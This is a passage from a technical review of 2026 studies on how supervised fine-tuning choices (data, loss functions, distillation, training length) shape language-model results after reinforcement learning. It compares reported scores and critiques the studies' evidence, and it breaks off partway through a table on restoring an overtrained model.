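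That advice assumes a base model that can learn from RL alone. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model rose from an average of 27.6% to 49.6% without any SFT. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which Ding and colleagues used to check their findings, rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%. It could hardly produce a correct answer, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. For such a model, SFT supplies nearly all of the ability:

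| Llama 3.2 (3B) trained on | After SFT | Best score after RL |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 selected examples | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy examples | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000 hard examples | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 examples | 67.7 | 70.4 |

In the Llama runs, the gap between the smallest and largest datasets grew from 43.5 to 45.4 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best ceilings for the same two datasets were only about 7 points apart. However, this comparison exaggerates the difference between the base models, because the Llama scores were measured in 200-step runs, while the Qwen ceilings are estimates for unlimited RL.

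The Llama runs were short, which could also make SFT look more valuable than it is. But short runs cannot explain why SFT looked harmful in the experiment with short mathematics solutions, where the SFT models started ahead and lost their lead within the run.

The RL recipe also affects how much a model appears to have left to gain. In Ding and colleagues' study, a simpler recipe reached 78.1 from the Qwen checkpoint trained for six passes through the 889,000 examples, while the main recipe had an estimated ceiling of 83.1 from the same checkpoint. Plasticity therefore depends on the recipe as well as the model, and a model that seems to have little left to gain may need different RL rather than less SFT.

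### Predicting the final score before RL

Kang and colleagues propose two measures that developers can calculate before RL to choose between models, in case the SFT score is misleading. One is the loss on held-out SFT examples. When a model trains on the same examples repeatedly, this loss eventually rises even while test scores improve, a sign that the model is fitting those examples too closely. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL. A developer can therefore rule out any model that has both a lower SFT score and a higher loss than another.

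Their other measure is pass@64, which they estimate from 256 answers per question. Suppose a model solves a question 1% of the time. The question adds almost nothing to pass@1, but it adds much more to pass@64 because the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 47%. GRPO can also learn from this question, since a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct answer about 15% of the time.

The table compares how well each measure predicted the score after RL. R² again refers to models left out of the fit.

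| What varied in SFT | Model | Rank correlation: pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 | R²: pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
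| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 predicted final scores better than pass@1 in every row. It also did so among Llama 3 models with similar SFT budgets, so its predictions did not merely reflect how long each model had trained. But each row covers only 10 to 17 models, and a rank correlation of 0.78 among ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95. The predictions and final scores also use the same seven tests, so any peculiarity of those questions affects both.

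There are no loss entries for the choice of examples because each dataset had its own held-out set, so a low loss might mean only that a dataset was easy to imitate. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every model on the same 199 held-out solutions. Across their datasets, the lowest loss reached during SFT correlated at −0.92 with the ceiling for Qwen2.5-7B, and at −0.96 with the best score after RL for Llama 3.2. All of their solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. With different teachers, a common held-out set would favour models whose teacher wrote in the same style as the held-out solutions.

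Pass@k can also fail as a predictor. For the Mistral models that differed in examples and passes, pass@64 ranked the candidates well but predicted their final scores poorly, with an R² of 0.57 and a reported error of 0.32. The failure is clearer in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Among their pretraining checkpoints, a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. But SFT raised pass@32 on GSM8K well above the base checkpoint's, and after RL the two models had about the same pass@1. A developer relying on pass@32 would have expected the SFT model to do better. Pass@k seems safer for choosing among models with similar kinds of SFT than for deciding whether to use SFT at all.

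## Experiments that compare supervised methods before identical RL

Several studies from 2026 kept the training questions the same, varied the SFT method, and then applied the same RL to every version of a base model. In some, the method with the better score before RL gave the worse final model. In others, methods with nearly equal scores before RL led to very different final scores, in one case almost 12 points apart.

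### Losses that lead before RL and trail after it

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared many SFT losses on logic puzzles in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 100,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B, then ran GRPO from each resulting model. Their main comparison covers 19 models.

The standard loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's next token. Most alternatives change how much unlikely tokens count, and some add a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The table gives pass@1 on puzzles from SynLogic, a collection that programs generate and check.

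| SFT loss | Effect | 1.7B before RL | 1.7B after RL | 4B before RL | 4B after RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | $-\log p$ on every token | 22.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| TopLogP | $-\log p$, likely tokens only | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| BottomLogP | $-\log p$, unlikely tokens only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| TopP | $1-p$, likely tokens only | 13.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
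| BottomP | $1-p$, unlikely tokens only | 3.8 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| TALR | less weight on unlikely tokens | 8.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 36.4 |
| Power loss | $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$ on every token | 8.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| KL penalty, 0.03 | stays loosely near the original | 10.0 | 42.8 | – | – |
| KL penalty, 0.3 | stays closer | 5.0 | 22.5 | – | – |
| KL penalty, 1.0 | stays very close | 5.0 | 8.8 | – | – |

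With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TopLogP started just behind standard SFT and finished 20 points behind it after RL. The model with the strongest KL penalty finished lower still. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they warn that a developer might choose TopLogP for having the best score before RL and end up with the worst model after it. TopLogP is not a bad preparation for RL in general, since with the 4-billion-parameter model it had the best final score of the losses in the table.

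Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles with one answer to each. A score near 20% would then have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 2.5-point difference between TopLogP and standard SFT before RL amounts to two puzzles, while the 20-point difference after RL is more than three times its standard error. Before RL, standard SFT at 1.7 billion parameters also has a pass@8 of 27.5% but a pass@128 of 20.0%, which is impossible if both come from the same evaluation.

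TopLogP's score halved during RL, so that run may have failed. But even without it, starting scores predicted final scores poorly. The rank correlation between scores before and after RL is about 0.2 across the ten losses at 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.5 across the seven at 4 billion. Kang and colleagues had seen models trained on repeated data lose their lead during RL, but they found correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 when they varied the data. Starting scores may be less useful for choosing a loss than for choosing a dataset, but there are too few models here to establish that.

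The order can also change when every model improves, as it did in *PriFT*. DFT takes its token weights from the model being trained, whereas PriFT takes them from a frozen copy of the original model. PriFT-prob uses the frozen model's probability for the token, and PriFT-mass drops a token if the frozen model puts more than half of its probability on more likely tokens. The researchers then trained each model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests with 16 answers per question.

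| SFT method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before RL | After RL | Qwen3-8B-Base before RL | After RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | 17.8 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 42.7 |
| DFT | 31.4 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| PriFT-prob | 31.4 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 32.7 | 39.0 | 39.2 | 47.7 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DFT's lead over standard SFT shrank from 13.6 points before RL to 3.0 after, or 22% of its original size. In log-odds, 18% of the lead remained, so scores bunching near 100% cannot explain the shrinkage. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DFT led by 13.1 points before RL and trailed by 3.0 afterwards.

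The original Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.9%, and standard SFT lowered that by almost 7 points before RL began. Part of the standard SFT model's gain from RL therefore only recovered that loss, but this cannot explain why it overtook the DFT model.

A likelier reason is that DFT gives more weight to tokens that already have high probability, which makes them likelier still and increases their weight again. In a model trained with DFT on medical questions, the probabilities of the tokens initially ranked highest moved towards 1, and those of the tokens initially ranked lowest moved towards 0. A model with such concentrated probabilities tries fewer alternatives during RL. With the 8-billion-parameter model, RL raised pass@16 by only 2 points after DFT, compared with 15 after standard SFT.

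SFT methods can keep their ranking after RL. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an SFT method that protects the main structure of the pretrained weights, then ran DAPO on three models. On tests outside the training domain, a competing method often started lower and gained more from DAPO, but on average it did not catch up.

### Equal scores before RL and unequal scores after it

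The gap between two models can narrow during RL because scores bunch together, because the stronger model was lucky in the first evaluation, or because the weaker one had more easy problems left to learn. None of these explains why two models with equal scores before RL would have different scores after it. If that difference is too large to be chance, SFT must have left a difference between the models that their starting scores did not show.

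DFT and PriFT-prob use the same weighting formula and differ only in which model supplies the probabilities. Before RL, they scored within 0.3 points of each other at both model sizes. After RL, PriFT-prob led by 3.4 points with the smaller model and 6.6 with the larger. It had already led on pass@16 before RL, by 9.5 and 6.4 points respectively. However, among the four 8-billion-parameter models, standard SFT had the lowest pass@16 before RL and the highest afterward.

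Larger separations appear in studies of on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model writes its own answers and a teacher model assesses every token. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, train the student to reduce its KL divergence from the teacher at each token,

$$d_t = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(a \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

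averaged over the tokens of its own answers. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $q$ is the teacher and $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. Like RL, this trains the model on answers it produces itself. Unlike RL, it gives feedback on every token, and that feedback depends on the teacher's probabilities and not on whether the final answer is correct.

Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base either with this method or with SFT on correct solutions from the same teacher, Qwen3-14B. Both methods used nearly the same questions in the same order. They then trained several checkpoints from each method with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured the average score on seven mathematics and science tests.

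Before RL, the SFT and on-policy distillation checkpoints had similar scores, with SFT slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, all the runs that started from SFT scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, while all those that started from on-policy distillation scored between 38.5% and 43.1%. The SFT runs had stopped improving by about step 100, but the others were still improving at the end, so a shorter experiment would have understated the difference.

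These ranges cover different checkpoints from one preparation run per method, not repeated runs with different random seeds, so an unlucky SFT run could have affected every SFT checkpoint. The SFT recipe may also have been weak. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one the team used for SFT elsewhere in the study, and it cut examples off at about 6,000 tokens, while on-policy distillation and RL allowed answers of up to about 8,000.

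On-policy distillation also led to higher final scores than SFT in repeats with smaller models, but these are weaker evidence. After RL, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.7–27.5% if it had started from on-policy distillation and 23.1–25.7% if it had started from SFT. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had 200 steps of RL, scored 20.1–21.5% and 18.7–19.6% respectively. Both models already scored higher with on-policy distillation when RL began, so some of the final difference may predate RL.

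Among the 4-billion-parameter checkpoints from on-policy distillation, the one with the highest score before RL also scored highest after it, at 43.1%. Later checkpoints, whose scores had already fallen during distillation, reached between 38.5% and 40.8% after RL. The score before RL can therefore help a developer decide when to stop training with one method, even if it doesn't help them choose between methods.

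In another comparison of these methods, the gap widened in some cases and narrowed in others. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter text and vision-language models, each with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

| Model | Start of RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Text | No preparation | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Text | SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| Text | On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |
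| Vision-language | No preparation | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Vision-language | SFT | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Vision-language | On-policy distillation | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In the text experiment, SFT scored 0.7 points higher than on-policy distillation before RL and 11.7 points lower afterwards. It also finished below the model that had gone straight to RL. In the vision-language experiment, RL closed most of the gap between the two methods, with SFT starting 7.8 points behind and finishing 1.7 behind. Dong and colleagues point out that the RL in that experiment used mostly mathematical questions while the 20 tests covered many other abilities, which may have left less room for differences to appear.

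Two of the text models had almost the same scores before RL but finished 7.3 points apart. On questions from the RL set, the unprepared model and the one from on-policy distillation began with similar pass@1 (18.4% and 19.3%) and pass@64 (80.4% and 80.0%). In groups of eight answers, both would have produced a mixture of correct and wrong answers for about 54% of questions, so GRPO had nearly the same amount of material to learn from at the start.

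### Agents that learn to predict what their commands will do

A smaller change to SFT produced the separation in *Don't Mask the Environment*. An agent working in a computer terminal issues a command, reads the output and chooses its next command. Standard SFT trains it to reproduce only the commands and reasoning in recorded sessions. The researchers trained another version to also predict the terminal's output, which made up about 45% of the tokens. The agent never has to write this output in use, but predicting it requires some knowledge of what a command will do.

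Both versions learned from the same 50,000 sessions, recorded with DeepSeek-V3.2, and then went through 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 other terminal tasks. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 4-billion-parameter models had pass@1 scores of 4.5% after standard SFT and 4.4% after SFT with output prediction. After RL, the scores were 5.6% and 7.2%. On a separate test of code editing, RL raised the standard SFT model's score from 1.4% to 9.7% and the output-prediction model's from 1.0% to 13.9%.

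The two 8-billion-parameter versions reached the same training reward but learned different behaviour. With 16 attempts per task, the model from standard SFT solved 21 tasks at least once and the other model solved 24, although the other model was less likely to solve a task on a single attempt. The standard model still solved fewer tasks when its sampling temperature was raised to make its outputs equally varied. A difference of three tasks is small, and the reported standard errors do not include variation between RL runs.

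Higher training reward can also be misleading. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) ran 300 steps of GRPO on three versions of a 4-billion-parameter agent: the base model, one trained to imitate a stronger agent, and one trained on written critiques of its actions. The imitation-trained model earned more reward than the base model during training but did no better on new tasks. The critique-trained model finished about 5% ahead of both. The researchers suspect that imitation taught the agent habits specific to the training tasks, which RL then strengthened.

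### PEAR and the mismatch explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to a mismatch between the example answers and those the model writes itself. During SFT, the model practises continuing the teacher's partial answers, but during RL it has to continue its own. Suppose a teacher often makes a substitution followed by a long calculation that the student would almost never write. SFT makes the student more likely to start with that substitution, but the student may have no good way to continue.

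Their remedy, PEAR, gives less weight to a token if the student would be unlikely to continue as the example does. For an example of $T$ tokens, the weight of token $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the example. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each token in the example, divide the student's probability for it by the teacher's.
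2. For each position, multiply the ratios of all the later tokens.
3. Reduce the influence of distant tokens slightly, with $\gamma = 0.999$, and limit extreme values.
4. Multiply the token's ordinary SFT loss by the result.

Suppose two tokens remain after the substitution. The teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The product of the ratios is 0.12/0.72, so the substitution gets a sixth of its usual weight. In practice, limits prevent a single later token from lowering the weight by more than 8%, but 50 unlikely tokens in a row can still lower it to about 2% of its usual value.

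This is a form of importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. In theory, multiplying the ratios for a whole answer would turn an average over the teacher's answers into an average over the student's. The products become very unstable for long answers, so the limits are needed.

PEAR's largest gain on puzzles came when RL used a different collection, Enigmata. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 13.1% after standard SFT and RL, and 38.3% after PEAR and the same RL. PEAR's advantage at the other three model sizes was 4.7 to 10.3 points.

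On the original SynLogic puzzles, one PEAR model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 20.0% before RL, slightly below standard SFT, and 45.0% after RL, compared with 30.0% for standard SFT. Another PEAR model of the same size fell from 32.5% to 22.5%. The model trained with the weakest KL penalty, a much simpler change to the loss, reached 42.8%, nearly as high as the better PEAR model's score.

### Does mismatch cause the different results?

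If the student's ability to continue an example is what matters, weighting each token only by its own ratio should help less than PEAR. Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics with four model sizes. After RL, the single-token version scored 1 to 6 points below standard SFT at three sizes, while PEAR scored 3 to 5 points above standard SFT at all four. This is good evidence that weights based on such ratios should take later tokens into account. But PriFT-prob also considers only one token at a time, and it gave better final models than standard SFT, so taking later tokens into account is not the only way to prepare a model better for RL.

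The researchers also argue that PEAR helps most where the mismatch is largest. Its biggest average gain in mathematics, from 14% to 39%, came with DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from a teacher in another model family. However, He and colleagues had measured 84.9% on MATH-500 for this model without further training, while it scored 36% after standard SFT and RL and 72% after PEAR and RL. Differences in evaluation could explain some of the shortfall, but PEAR may have helped mainly by damaging an already good model less than standard SFT did.

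A more direct test changes who writes the answers but keeps the teacher's feedback on every token. Dong and colleagues ran this test on their vision-language model with two versions of the KL loss. Reverse KL, the version in the formula above, penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. Forward KL penalises it for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability.

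| Answers written by | KL loss | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Student | Reverse | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student | Forward | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Teacher | Forward | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Training on student-written answers gave better results both before and after RL, as the mismatch explanation predicts. The advantage shrank from 3.6 points to 1.1 with reverse KL and grew from 4.1 to 5.7 with forward KL. With student-written answers, reverse KL led by 0.5 points before RL, but forward KL led by 1.9 afterwards. Mismatch in the answers cannot explain this reversal, because the student wrote them in both cases and only the form of the loss differed.

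*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied the same two factors in smaller models and found no consistent advantage for student-written answers. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best configuration with student-written answers reached 72%, and the best with teacher-written answers reached 73%. Student-written answers helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not consistently last after later RL.

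Methods that differ in mismatch can also reach similar scores after RL. Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, prepared a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model for geometry problems by on-policy distillation and by two versions of SFT. After closely matched RL, the best scores were 53.6%, 53.8% and 53.1%. On-policy distillation led on pass@16 by 2.0 and 5.2 points before RL, but afterwards all three models were within 1.1 points of one another. On-policy distillation also used all 2,101 training problems, while SFT used only the 807 that the teacher solved. But Shen cites a score of 53.3% for GRPO with no preparation, so this task may leave little room for the methods to differ.

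Closeness to the teacher is not a complete explanation either. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), a study of multimodal models, found that producing answers closer in meaning to the teacher's helped but was not enough to explain the gain from better preparation. In the text experiment by Dong and colleagues, the SFT model agreed with the teacher's most likely token slightly more often than the on-policy distillation model did (94.3% versus 93.8%), though it matched the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens less well. The researchers suggest that RL can make use of these alternative tokens, but they did not test this by changing them directly.

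The terminal agents are the clearest case that a mismatch in the answers does not explain. Both versions imitated the same commands from the same teacher, but only one also learned to predict the output. After standard SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted the output less well than the base model did. When the researchers paired commands with output from other sessions, pass@1 before RL fell from 7.9% to 3.7%, so the output had to match the command for the method to work as well.

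They also varied the output's weight in the SFT loss. As it rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after RL rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. A single lucky run probably wouldn't produce such a steady trend, although the smallest step is well within the noise.

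## Starting points from which RL fails to improve

All the terminal agents improved with RL, but other models have gained nothing or become worse. This happens when SFT stops before the model can earn any reward, and it can also happen when SFT continues for too long.

### Too little preparation

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve Sudoku puzzles one move at a time. The model wrote only its next move, without reasoning, and earned a reward of 1 for completing the puzzle and 0 otherwise. They compared three inputs to the model: the starting board with a list of its moves since then, the current board alone, and the full history of boards and moves. The current board is a "Markov state", meaning it contains everything needed to choose the next move.

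RL runs started from checkpoints saved at 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the SFT run. From the 21% checkpoint, all three designs earned zero reward throughout RL, since GRPO learns nothing when every rollout fails. From the 43% checkpoint, the two designs that showed the current board began to improve, while the one with only a list of moves stayed at zero. Even when RL started from the 100% checkpoint, the list-of-moves model never reached the reward that the current-board model reached from the 43% checkpoint.

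RL can still improve a model that starts with a low score. The table gives results from Yuan and Xie's main experiments with the same base model, each after a brief SFT stage. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Futoshiki is a number puzzle similar to Sudoku.

| Puzzle | What the model sees | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@128 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@128 after RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
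| Sudoku | List of moves | 0.3 | 23 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Sudoku | Current board | 20.0 | 99 | 86.0 | 94 |
| Sokoban | List of moves | 0.5 | 37 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Sokoban | Current board | 0.2 | 14 | 89.7 | 93 |
| Futoshiki | List of moves | 6.6 | 94 | 61.3 | 84 |
| Futoshiki | Current board | 8.5 | 98 | 79.8 | 96 |

On Sokoban, the current-board model started behind on both measures and finished almost 89 points ahead on pass@1. Choosing between the models by their starting pass@k, which predicted final scores well for Kang and colleagues, would have meant choosing the wrong one. Yuan and Xie's explanation is that many different sequences of moves lead to the same board. A model given the board can apply what it learned from one success to all of those sequences, while one given only the moves has to learn each sequence separately.

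*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar threshold in SFT loss. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered questions about invented people by combining facts it had memorised with facts given in the prompt. SFT taught recall and reading as separate skills, and RL then used questions that needed both. Starting RL after 1,000 SFT steps, at a training loss of about 0.44, gave poor results. Starting after 2,000 steps, at a loss of about 0.16, gave far better results, although the score before RL had risen only moderately. Performance after RL peaked when RL started at about 3,000 steps, with a loss of 0.05. These values apply to short answers written from templates and don't indicate the right loss for long mathematical solutions.

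In the same study, some copies of the model gained little from RL even though they started with plenty of correct answers. The researchers had trained these copies directly on a small share of the combined questions, enough to match the starting score of the model with separate skills. The same RL nearly doubled that model's scores but added almost nothing to those of the other copies.

With more direct training, the order reversed on questions about relationships that had not appeared in any training question. The directly trained model rose from 26.1% to 33.1%, and the model with separate skills rose from 22.4% to 50.5%. The model with separate skills also did better over three training runs, averaging 48.8% against 31.5%. In a repeat of the experiment with a small Llama model, however, direct training still gave the better final score on familiar question types, 83.8% against 74.9%.

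### A tool-using model that collapsed from both ends

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed failures after both short and long SFT in one model. They used example solutions from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to teach a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. After one epoch, the model called the tool often but with little benefit, repeating checks or getting stuck in loops, and its accuracy fell. Later in training, the calls began to produce useful intermediate results, and pass@1 was higher at epoch 16 than at epoch 8.

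RL runs that started from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. The failure from epoch 1 is easy to understand, because the model had learned to call the tool regularly but not yet to use the results. The final model started from epoch 8 and scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 and 82.5% on BeyondAIME, a harder test. The original model had scored 88.8% and 65.9% without tools, so the gains reflect SFT, RL and access to the tool combined.

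Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse from epoch 16 to a mismatch between two pieces of software. An inference engine samples the answers quickly, and a training engine then recalculates the probability of each token and updates the model. The two engines should agree on these probabilities, but when a token is unlikely, even a small numerical difference can greatly change the ratio between them. For example, if the engines give a likely token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, the ratio is 1.02, but if they give an unlikely token 0.0010 and 0.0004, the ratio is 2.5. RL uses such ratios to measure how much the model has changed since it generated an answer, so a large mismatch distorts the update.

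The mismatch was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to copy quirks of its teacher, and that tool output, which the model did not write, made it more likely to produce very improbable tokens. This is plausible, but to show that the mismatch caused the collapse, one would have to remove the mismatch at epoch 16 and run RL again.

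The RL settings also affected stability. Training collapsed when the team made four updates from each batch of rollouts, and making only one update fixed this. Rollout routing replay improved stability further. The model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, and this method makes the training engine use the same parameters that the inference engine selected. So the SFT checkpoint is not always the cause of a collapse. The best stopping point also differs between models, since the team chose 12 epochs for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe.

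Long SFT does not always hurt performance after RL. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, a checkpoint with a loss of 0.0004, which had almost memorised its training data, did about as well after RL as the one with a loss of 0.05.

### Does low entropy cause the failure?

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, attribute RL's failure to improve some models to a loss of variety in their outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for up to 5.8 epochs. From five checkpoints, they then ran 400 steps of GRPO with 8 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds. The table gives averages on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more test cases. Entropy is in nats, which are based on natural logarithms.

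| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before RL has the lowest peak score, 32.5 points below that of the one-epoch checkpoint. These peaks come from evaluations during training with 20 answers per problem. The last two columns come from a larger evaluation with 128 answers per problem, in which the one-epoch model still overtakes the other after RL but leads by only 4.4 points. All five models have a lower pass@10 after RL than before it.

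The two evaluations are hard to reconcile. The one-epoch model stayed close to its peak of about 80% until the end of training, yet scored 59.7% in the larger evaluation. Sampling more answers makes a pass@10 estimate steadier but does not change its average, so it cannot account for the 20-point difference. Aphale and Liu do not explain the difference, and until someone does, it is safer to rely on the smaller reversal.

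They propose a vicious circle in which long SFT makes a model's rollouts nearly identical, so the rollouts earn identical rewards and GRPO has nothing to learn from. With groups of eight rollouts, more than half of the groups give no signal once the success rate falls below 8.3%. In the run they describe step by step, the 5.8-epoch model's pass@1 fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200.

A missing signal explains the collapse less well than it explains why a collapsed model would struggle to recover. The 5.8-epoch model began RL at 18.7%, where most groups should still have contained both correct and wrong answers. A missing signal would also leave the score roughly unchanged, so something else probably lowered it at first. The model partly recovered after step 200, with pass@10 rising from 17.6% to 33.1%.

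Aphale and Liu contrast this with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35% to 41% of problems on a single attempt before RL. All four of its checkpoints improved slightly. Their pass@10 scores ranged from 83.8% to 86.0% before RL and from 84.1% to 88.4% after it, so RL did not bring them closer together, although Aphale and Liu describe the result as compression.

Shen reached the opposite conclusion about entropy. The geometry model prepared by on-policy distillation began RL with an entropy of 0.10 to 0.16, roughly five to eight times that of the two SFT versions, which stayed between 0.015 and 0.04. Its entropy was still higher late in training, at 0.067 to 0.11, yet the best scores after RL differed by less than a point. On MathVista, a broader test of visual mathematics, all the models were within 1.2 points of one another on pass@16 before and after RL.

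The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shen ran RL from two SFT versions trained for 100 steps, but not from a third, overtrained version that had lost 9.5 points on MathVista after 200 steps. The results therefore show that a model with low entropy can do as well after RL as one with high entropy, but not that long SFT is harmless. Shen also notes that the study had no independent training seeds, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance.

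The studies also measured entropy differently. Aphale and Liu calculated it only just before the model begins its answer. Shen averaged it over all the tokens of sampled answers, and answers can vary a lot even when this average is small. An average of 0.03 nats over 300 tokens adds up to 9 nats for the whole answer, equivalent to an even choice among about 8,000 answers. Before RL, Shen's SFT models scored about 44% with one attempt and 69% to 72% with 16, so their answers varied in ways that affected the reward.

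*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* provides a more direct test, because two of its starting points had almost the same entropy, 0.071 and 0.072. RL greatly improved the one that had learned the separate skills but did little for the one trained directly on the combined questions. Aphale and Liu also found that raising entropy is not enough. They retrained the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but its pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4%. The added variety consisted mostly of irrelevant tokens.

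Low entropy is best treated as a symptom of long SFT, because in Aphale and Liu's data entropy fell as the number of epochs rose, as would anything else that long SFT damages. Pass@1 was also a stronger predictor of the peak score than entropy was, with a rank correlation of −0.75 compared with 0.69.

### An entropy check before RL

Aphale and Liu nevertheless propose using entropy to reject bad checkpoints. In the slides for their paper, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they advise developers to reject a checkpoint if its entropy before RL is below 0.18 nats, which saves all the compute for the RL run. They would also stop a run if its entropy fell by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which saves 62.5% of a 400-step run.

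The check would have rejected the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had an entropy of 0.163, although the slides say the check selects it and so raises the final pass@10 from 55.3% to 64.3%. In the seed used to set the cutoff, only the checkpoints at 1.0 and 3.8 epochs pass, and they averaged 59.7% and 56.6% after RL. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint also passes the later check, although it had the second-worst peak score. The reported gain of 9 points therefore comes from knowing the results in advance.

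DeepSeek-Coder's three checkpoints at 5.8 epochs were also close to the cutoff, averaging 0.185 nats. The reported spread means that at least one of the three must have been below 0.18, but they still improved on average. The paper states that the exact cutoffs apply only to the Qwen model, a more cautious claim than the one in the slides.

### Attempts to restore an overtrained model

Adding a KL penalty during RL did not help the overtrained Qwen model. With a multiplier of 0.01, peak pass@10 in one seed fell from 52.7% to 46.1% for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, and from 82.4% to 68.4% for the one-epoch checkpoint. Aphale and Liu tried no other multiplier.

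Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, had more success by changing the model's weights before RL. This group, based mainly in Hong Kong, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model called EvoLM on mathematics for 2 epochs and for 32. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Their repair, which they call Rejuvenation, has two steps:

1. Average the weights of the overtrained model with those of the base model, half and half.
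2. Find the neurons that contribute most to the overtrained model's most overconfident tokens, and reset them to their values in the base model.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Starting point | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | Other tests before RL | Other tests after RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
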